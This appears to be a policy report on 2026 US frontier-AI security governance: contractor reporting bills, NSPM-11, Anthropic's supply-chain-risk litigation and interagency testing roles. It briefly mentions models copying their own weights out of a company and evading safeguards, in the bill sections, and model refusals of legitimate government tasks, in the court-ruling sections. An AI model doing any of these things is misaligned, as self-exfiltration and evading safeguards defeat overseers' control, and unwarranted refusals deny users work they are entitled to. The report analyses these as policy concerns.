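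Congress also set no minimum score and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Omitting a score is defensible, since a number written into law in 2025 would already look outdated, but a model can't fail the assessment unless the team decides what counts as failing. The section requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, which gives the committees a regular chance to ask about the team's criteria.

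### What the NSA director adds

Section 5 of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, gives the Secretary two more jobs, shared with the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence. Both were due on October 3, 2026.

Section 5(e) requires the three to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk and guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices" for the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. The NSA director acts here as National Manager. The Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury departments also take part, so the same baseline could later spread to civilian agencies.

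Section 5(f) requires the Secretary, working through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing AI and confirming that it meets its requirements. The methods must also ensure that high-security systems still meet their requirements after they go into service. A supplier can change a model's behavior with an update, so a test result from March may be a poor guide to the system in use in June.

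Neither provision gives the NSA director power over a company. The baseline binds agencies, which would pass it on to suppliers through their contracts.

It is unconfirmed whether the Secretary met the October deadline. The memorandum sends both documents to White House officials for review first and sets no date for publication. It also allows the testing methods to be classified and calls for publishing them only "where appropriate." The Secretary could therefore have delivered both documents on time without either being made public.

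A third task was due the same day. Section 4(a) required the Secretary and the intelligence agencies to update their buying procedures so that the newest models from several suppliers reach government users quickly. The memorandum called for faster purchases and standard tests at the same time, and the assessment method under section 1533 is due eight months later. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how, or whether, officials would coordinate the two efforts. The department clearly risks signing multiyear agreements on the new fast track and then finding that the tests require access or records the agreements don't provide. A clause obliging suppliers to accept later testing standards would be a simple fix.

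NSPM-11 also tells agencies to use contract clauses or other means to enforce its rule against suppliers disabling military AI systems.

### An office with a new name and fewer names on its website

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships continue. The presidential order behind the renaming also gave the NSA's center its new name. The order does not change contracts or regulations, so the office's head, Cameron Stanley, still has the job of leading the section 1533 team.

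It has become harder to find out who else works on it. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website lists only Stanley and a deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for commanding forces and combining intelligence. An anonymous source said that the officer named to that post in the summer had left and that several other senior jobs were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI startup, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail."

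A company that discovers a flaw in a model needs to know whom to call, and Congress needs to know whom to question when a deadline passes. The structure also has a weakness that predates the new name. Stanley's office, which exists to spread AI through the military as fast as it can, also leads the team that decides whether the AI is good enough. Stanley reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Having the same manager oversee deployment and assessment saves time, but it also means that bad test results go to someone who has promised quick delivery.

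### Bills that would make contractors report

The standards in section 1513 will eventually include incident reporting, but members of Congress have proposed more specific duties. The main bill is S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. It would give the Secretary 180 days to issue regulations for large AI contractors. The regulations would cover companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions, including a $1 billion threshold for research spending. They would probably apply to the leading developers and very few other companies.

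Covered companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they secure their models and who has access to the weights and to training. They would also have to disclose past break-ins, sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own. At least once every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights, to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of learning that the problem is material.

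The certificate may be the most powerful part. Security at a fast-growing company changes every week as new staff arrive and new clusters open, and a company official would have to sign a statement about it four times a year. Signing a false statement could lead to a fraud case.

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on June 2, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656. Much of it concerns how the military may use AI, with limits on nuclear targeting, autonomous weapons and the analysis of people in the United States. Section 5 would add a reporting clause to suppliers' new contracts and, within 90 days, to their existing ones. The requirement has no dollar minimum, but it applies only to companies that provide the department with a "frontier" model, and the Secretary decides which models those are.

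The bill defines incidents unusually well. It covers the theft of weights, a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company, and a foreign adversary's efforts to obtain a company's intellectual property by deception, which might include distillation. A company that found thousands of fraudulent accounts run by a Chinese firm would have to decide whether the firm was acting for the Chinese government. Even the NSA could say only that Beijing was "likely" aware of such campaigns.

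The overlap between the 72-hour and seven-day categories needs fixing. The first includes evidence of a material vulnerability "relating to" the theft of weights, and the second includes a material vulnerability that could permit a model's extraction, so many flaws would fit both. A careful lawyer would choose 72 hours, and the guidance that the Secretary must write within 90 days could settle which deadline applies.

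Reports would go to Michael's office and then to several others, including the NSA's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command. The armed services committees would be notified within seven days. S. 4656 would thus settle how the people who track foreign hackers learn what has been taken, which the voluntary partnerships leave open.

A third measure, which the House passed as part of its 2027 defense bill, would create a department-wide program for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through daily operation. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls it the first of its kind and notes that it provides for protected disclosures, though other details remain vague. An officer who saw a model invent a fact in an intelligence summary could presumably report the error through the program. It seems aimed mainly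 at faults in the military's systems and less at theft from a supplier's own network.

| | S. 5601 | S. 4656 | House program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Suppliers with AI deals of $100 million or more that meet other conditions | Suppliers of models the Secretary designates as frontier | AI systems across the department |
| Stolen weights | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Unclear |
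| Dangerous flaw or behavior | Seven days | Seven days | No public deadline |
| Regular duty | Certify information every 90 days | None beyond updates on incidents | None known for suppliers |

Some version of these ideas could become law within weeks. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, 18 to 9 (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*), but Democrats blocked debate on it in July, partly over the war with Iran. Leaders have since negotiated a joint text. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that on December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step toward a Senate vote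 on a large bill that would keep the government funded and could include the defense act. Thune hoped to release the text that weekend, before funding runs out on December 11.

Until that text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can say which AI provisions survived. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders have agreed to include three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. That shows support for strict measures on AI, though the campaign for chip restrictions is older and better organized. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described reporting by AI contractors on insider threats as part of the defense bill. A milder alternative, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the Secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats within 180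 days and assess the risks within a year.

Senate Amendment 6561, from Banks and the California Democrat Adam Schiff, concerns collaboration on "adversarial threats and AI security risks." Its definitions begin with antitrust law, so it may be meant to let developers share information about attacks without fear of a lawsuit. If so, it would fill a gap in how the 2015 information-sharing law covers distillation.

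The House bill also contains a framework for quickly putting new AI models into service, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Like the White House, Congress is asking for both speed and caution in the same document.

### What a contractor would have to report after a theft

Suppose a developer has a $150 million AI contract with the department and meets the other conditions in S. 5601. At nine on a Monday morning its security team finds that someone has copied the weights of its next model from a training cluster. The military doesn't use that model yet, and the copy of the older model on the classified cloud is untouched.

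Today the company might have no duty to report a breach to the Pentagon. The standard cybersecurity clause in defense contracts requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected machines for 90 days. It applies only when an incident affects systems that hold protected defense information, or the company's ability to provide support that the contract calls operationally critical. A training cluster usually involves neither. The company's own agreement may require more, since officials can negotiate extra terms, but the full agreements are not public. The company would most likely call the FBI for help, and its lawyers would discuss any further steps.

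If the thief had taken files from a system that held protected defense information, the company would have to report by nine on Thursday. Under the current rules, the duty to report depends on which system the thief reached, although the more valuable model was on the other one.

If the regulations follow the apparent purpose of S. 5601, the company would have to report by Thursday morning in either case. The bill's stated aim is to protect the department from risks from contractors' security practices, which would cover a weakly guarded training cluster. S. 4656 would leave less room for argument, because its clause covers any model the contractor develops, trains or hosts. If the team also found that a faulty access system had let the thief in, S. 5601 would require a second report within seven days after the company learns that the fault was material.

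After receiving the notice, the department could warn other suppliers that use the same access system and ask the NSA to look for signs of the stolen model abroad. It might also delay buying the model, because an adversary with its own copy can spend months looking for inputs that make the model misbehave, and then use them against the military's version.

None of this would bring the weights back. Without limits on the speed of outgoing data, a few terabytes can leave a data center in hours, so even a prompt report would probably arrive after the theft was complete. The bigger limitation is that the deadline runs from when the company notices the theft, and an intelligence service skilled enough to steal frontier weights may be skilled enough to hide it. The deadline also doesn't make companies look harder for thefts, and a company can reduce what it has to report by looking less.

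The regular disclosures under S. 5601 might do more against that kind of attacker, since they don't depend on catching anyone. If the Pentagon already knew that 400 people at one company could access the weights and 30 at another, it could ask the first company why. But the department would then hold descriptions of every large developer's defenses in one place, and that collection would be worth stealing. S. 4656 requires the Secretary to establish procedures to protect such information, and a final law on regular disclosures would need to do at least as much.

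The attention to insiders also creates a risk that companies unsure of what counts as a reportable insider threat will report people because of where they were born. The industry employs many foreign researchers, and Banks has warned in particular about Chinese nationals working in American laboratories. Clear examples in the regulations, based on conduct such as copying files to a private account, would reduce this risk.

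### Companies with no defense contract

All of these measures depend on a sale, so a company that never sells to the Defense Department does not have to report to it, and section 1513 will not apply to that company, however capable its models become. Safe Superintelligence, which has released no models, is one example. Anthropic is a more awkward case. Chinese companies have gone to great lengths to copy its models, but it is missing from the May agreements, and S. 5601 would not apply to it if its remaining work for the department ended.

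The Secretary's other powers can further reduce the number of companies bound by the security terms. NSPM-11 tells agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly defy its policies, and the terms can't bind a company once it is dropped. A developer that finds the reporting duties too heavy can also stop selling to the military, giving up a small part of its revenue.

The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because the department's suppliers include companies that others depend on. Amazon and Google, for example, both host Anthropic's models. The clause in S. 4656, read literally, covers models that a contractor only hosts. If Amazon counted as a supplier of frontier models to the Pentagon, it would have to report a theft of Anthropic's weights from its servers even if Anthropic had no contract. Section 1513 also covers companies that store and host AI, but only for systems that the department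 acquires. Higher standards at the large cloud companies would tend to protect all their customers, since running one good security program is cheaper than running two.

That wouldn't help with a developer that runs its own data centers and sells nothing to the government. Congress could regulate such a company directly, as it does banks and nuclear plants, but none of these bills would do so. Vincent describes S. 5601 as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power ahead of any broader federal law. It makes sense as a stopgap because the companies most likely to lose an important model are mostly the ones the Pentagon wants to buy from, and covering most of them in 2027 is better than holding out for a complete rule that never passes.

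## What happens when a company refuses the military's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, which by itself keeps Claude out of the department's contracts. The NSA, which is part of the department, has an exception and uses Anthropic's Mythos model.

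### Two limits and a deadline

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2, 2026.

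By then Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. In fall 2025, during talks about Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

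Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft language for three months. A military operation abroad further strained the talks. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in it while talking to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear what troubled the executive. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

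Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon and Google, which host Anthropic's models, choose between Anthropic and the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no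 statute authorized that part of the order.

The formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. They didn't agree, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Who decides how the military uses a model?

The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove a chief executive. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a supplier's permission. "Mass surveillance" also has no settled legal definition, so a contract that bans it could lead to a dispute over its meaning, possibly during an operation. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want mass surveillance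 or weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised these concerns.

Anthropic's Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake would have grave consequences. He argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that lawfully holds millions of records about Americans has never had enough analysts to read them all, but a model could read them in a day. A promise to stay within the law therefore protects people less than it used to. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

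That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, because a customer who can leave isn't subject to a veto. But the department was entitled to leave, and Anthropic never disputed that. The lawsuits were about what else the government may do to a company it has stopped buying from.

### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

In a sworn statement, Anthropic's head of policy described the threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the government did not dispute this account. The 1950 act lets the government require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other orders. In 2020 the government used it to obtain ventilators for Covid patients.

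Hegseth might have tried to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the existing Claude Gov models without the two contractual limits. This would have been closer to the act's ordinary use, but the regulations generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic would have argued that its usage policy was one of them. Alternatively, the government could have ordered Anthropic to train a version of Claude that no longer refused certain tasks. That would have been much harder to defend, because the same regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

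No court had to decide, because by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation, Lawfare reported. The threat still hurt the government's case. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California lawsuit, wrote that using the act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it. A company could be both, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the military can't do without it. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software would make little sense.

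### Two supply-chain laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because each designation rested on its own statute. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the newer statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, while the older statute has no such rule.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
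| Who may use it | The Defense Department | Any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the agency can exclude | Suppliers of national security systems | Suppliers of information technology to the agency, including through its contractors |
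| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials, and an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the company and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |

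Neither law lets Hegseth stop a defense contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the government, but contractors' legal caution could still produce part of the boycott he had no power to order. Federal contracts carry a clause that bars excluded products from use "as part of the performance of the contract." National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that this could be read to cover a contractor's human resources software if it runs on Claude, and that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

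Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it.

### The California ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The ruling covered Trump's announcement, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252.

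On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have done the same without them. Much of the answer to the first question came from the officials' own words. Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a "master class in arrogance" in his post. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

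The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin was unpersuaded because the limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and gave the company clearances. The government's lawyers also said that the department feared secret changes to the model regardless of the contract's terms. If so, accepting the clause would not have protected Anthropic from the government's action.

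The designation also did not meet the government's own requirements. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Secretary's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

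Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a deployed Claude Gov model is static. The company can't alter it, turn it off or see what the military types into it, and any replacement has to pass the department's tests before use. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might hand over a secretly poisoned model in the future. Lin observed that many technology suppliers could try something similar with an update. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

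Lin found that the government had also denied Anthropic due process by punishing the company without first letting it answer the accusations. The judge rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The appeals court's answer

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When the court heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block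 US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's argument depends on the word "manipulate." Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product in a way that denies, disrupts or otherwise affects its function. Katsas read the word in its neutral sense, to arrange or control. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, and the company's motive doesn't matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions." The California ruling could stand alongside this one because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 doesn't.

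The majority saw a danger that a model would refuse at the wrong moment. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's explanation that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage." The court pointed to tasks that Claude had already refused for government users. In one known case, Claude refused a task for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

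*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, and so treated the company's influence over its own model as the security risk.

This argument has force. Congress used "any person" in the 2018 law even though the older law said "adversary," so it probably meant something broader. And if an air defense system doesn't fire, the soldier relying on it is in the same danger even if its designer meant well.

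The problem with this reasoning is that it covers every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review article adds that a software provider able to cut off a customer for not paying its bill could "deny" the government access in the same sense. The law still requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. But the court let Hegseth choose a clean break over a slower review of each system that used Claude, so these requirements may not restrain a future Secretary much.

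Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, and judges normally read such a phrase in light of its neighbors. Under a broader reading, Henderson warned, a contractor that holds to a lawful restriction must give in to the Secretary or risk being called a threat to national security. Henderson's reading seems better, because if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, the words about sabotage and malice add almost nothing.

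The two courts also described the facts differently. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Katsas wrote that the company could enforce them through training. Both are partly right, because Anthropic can't intervene after delivering the model but decides beforehand what it will tend to refuse. The department's testing would probably catch a common refusal but could miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. That is a reason not to use any company's language model at the moment a weapon is fired.

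On free speech, the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same history. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Anthropic's advocacy couldn't have provoked the department, which had tolerated it for a long time. Lin reasoned the same way about the limits. Because the demand for new terms and the public quarrel came to a head together, the earlier history can't show which one provoked the department. The order to cut off all commerce with Anthropic is better evidence of a wish to punish, since protecting military systems didn't require it.

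### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that section 4713 normally requires. The majority had treated such failures as harmless because following the procedure would not have changed the Secretary's decision. That is probably true of Hegseth, who had called the decision final on social media, but this reasoning makes the safeguard weakest when a Secretary has already made up their mind.

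In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to most software the government buys. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

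The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December, and the section 4713 ban remains in force. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold pending that ruling.

### The rule the White House wrote during the lawsuits

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, while both lawsuits were still undecided. Its section 2(c) bars suppliers from disabling or altering military AI systems without approval. In his March memo, Michael had expressed fear of such a shutdown in the middle of an operation.

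Anthropic could hardly have broken that rule with Claude Gov, since it can't access the model after delivery. The rule matters more for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can retire a version overnight and leave a military unit with one that behaves differently. The rule does less to settle the original dispute, because a limit written into a contract from the start doesn't disable or alter anything. The demand for all lawful uses therefore has to be based on Hegseth's January instruction and the contracts themselves.

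Under section 3(b), a company that commits repeated violations loses its government contracts unless an agency head grants a waiver. This is milder than a supply-chain designation in one respect, because the government can end the relationship without declaring the supplier a danger, the label that frightened Anthropic's other customers. Lin's ruling also left the government free to do this. But the company would have less to challenge in court, since agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience. It could still sue if it could show that the real motive was to punish speech.

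The waiver protects the agencies by letting a unit that has built its work around one model keep using it while the dispute continues. Planning is still difficult, because the permission may end within a year.

### Guarding a company that the department calls a risk

Neither designation stops the NSA from protecting Anthropic. Both concern what the government buys, and warning a company about a hacker isn't a purchase. NSPM-11 also allows a waiver for sharing threat intelligence with a company that has lost its contracts.

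The NSA has continued to work with Anthropic. Lin cited press reports that the agency had begun deploying Mythos around mid-April, six weeks after Hegseth ordered the department to drop the company. Defense One reported in August that the NSA had "carveouts" that let it use Mythos experimentally. No one has published the terms, so it isn't clear whether they rest on a formal waiver. In September the agency joined the advisory that named Anthropic as a target of Chinese distillation attacks. Seventeen days later the Defense Department won the ruling that upheld Anthropic's designation as a risk.

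These positions are easier to reconcile under section 4713 than under section 3252, since a company can be both a victim of theft and a supplier whose product might refuse an order. The NSA's exception is also less inconsistent than it looks. If Mythos declines to probe a network during an experiment, an analyst is delayed by an afternoon, which is far less serious than a weapon failing in combat. But the exception undercuts the claim that a complete break was the only option, because the department evidently could separate tolerable uses of Anthropic's models from intolerable ones when it wanted the model badly enough.

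The government has also caused the kind of interruption it feared from Anthropic. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June because of the Commerce Department's export controls.

The NSA's use of Mythos mainly benefits the NSA, so it is weak evidence that the agency would work to defend Anthropic's weights. The dispute could also hurt that work. Companies normally need a classified contract to keep a facility clearance, and a company without cleared staff can't read the warnings that matter most. The Senate's proposed intelligence-sharing pilot would admit only companies that serve the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, so Anthropic's place might depend on the NSA's exception. General Rudd, the NSA director, also answers to Hegseth, who accused Anthropic of "betrayal." A cautious official might decide that helping the company would hurt their career.

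The most lasting damage may be that AI developers become less candid with the government. In court, the government cited Claude's refusals at the CDC, although Anthropic had helped fix the problem, and a question that one executive had asked a vendor. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed. Protecting a model depends on its developer quickly admitting that something has gone wrong, and a company is less likely to call the NSA about a possible break-in if the Defense Department might use the call against it in a contract dispute.

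Congress could reduce that risk by barring the department, when it decides on contracts or designations, from using information a company reported to get protection. It could also open the Senate's pilot to any developer whose models are worth stealing, whether or not it sells to the government. Neither change would require the military to buy a model whose terms it dislikes.

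## How is the work divided, and should a civilian agency lead it?

Nine federal bodies divide the work on frontier AI, and most share at least one task with another. Under the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, the Commerce Department's AI testing center was the developers' main government contact. Since June 2026 the NSA director has had the more important job of deciding which models need early review, and the Commerce center, now called CAISI, has stopped publishing its findings. The NSA is the best agency to test models for hacking ability and to warn companies about foreign spies. A civilian agency would be a better main contact for the industry, because the NSA also exploits software flaws and can keep nearly all its work secret.

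### Who does what in December 2026

| Body | Main work on frontier AI | Who else holds the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Buys AI for the military and sets suppliers' security terms | Director of National Intelligence (methods for testing the government's own AI) |
| NSA | Decides which models are covered, tests their hacking ability, advises developers on theft | CAISI (testing models), Energy (helping developers with security) |
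| Director of National Intelligence | Sets priorities for spying on foreign AI, leads the White House's AI task force | Defense (testing methods), National Cyber Director (carrying out the September accord) |
| FBI | Investigates theft and foreign spying inside the country, warns victims | CISA and NSA (warnings) |
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks, helps hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | Treasury (software flaws), FBI and NSA (warnings) |
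| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, helps run the early-access framework | CISA (software flaws), NSA (early access) |
| Commerce | Tests models through CAISI, writes voluntary standards, controls exports | NSA (testing models) |
| Energy | Supplies nuclear expertise, helps developers with security | Defense, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence (helping developers) |
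| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House, advises on covered models | Director of National Intelligence (carrying out the accord) |

Two agencies can warn a company about the same hacker with little harm, but overlap in testing is a greater burden because a developer may have to negotiate terms and arrange secure access twice for one model. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, reports that some administration officials thought the June order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In NSPM-11, the White House did ask agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies, but only "when practicable."

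Early access to models has no single lead agency either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the lead agency for each task in the June order. It lists the NSA for the classified tests and pre-release access, and the Treasury for the framework through which companies disclose their models. Those two jobs are hard to tell apart, and the text of Executive Order 14409 gives both to the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries together.

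Some dangers are not clearly assigned to any agency. The order's tests cover only hacking, and no published part of the June directives assigns anyone to test whether a model could help build a biological or nuclear weapon. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, which might assign that work. CAISI has done some of this testing, but it now has less support from the White House.

### From Commerce to the NSA

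President Biden signed the earlier memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's forerunner, the "primary" government contact for private AI developers (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release for risks including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. It had 180 days to test at least two frontier models.

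The NSA's job was narrower. Its AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could help an attacker, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Every agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days. If a test revealed a serious danger to the public, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do. A company would therefore have dealt with one office, whichever agency had run the test.

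NSM-25 remained formally in force until June 2026, but the president who signed it left office three months after signing it, so it was never tested much.

The Trump administration published its own plan in July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes. Justin Curl sorted the plan by agency and counted roughly 125 to 150 policy actions. It left the Commerce center in charge of testing under its new name, CAISI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan called for CAISI to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models in partnership with their developers. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that it also called for the center to "publish evaluations" of Chinese models, as appropriate, and to check them for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Under the plan, Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies shared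 the job of protecting companies from theft.

Eleven months later, the June order made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models count as covered. Commerce kept a right to be consulted, through its standards institute, on the tests and the framework. Three days after the order, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25. It is addressed to fifteen officials, not including the Commerce Secretary.

The idea of classified NSA hacking tests therefore predated 2026. Under the 2024 arrangement, Commerce would have received the results and then talked to the company. Now the NSA director uses the results to decide how the government will treat the model.

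### CAISI stops publishing

Within days of the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models for the government's use. White House officials had also made it take down a May announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

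OpenAI was among the companies that spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power. The companies' support is a point in CAISI's favor, though a developer may also like the agency because it can't stop a model's release.

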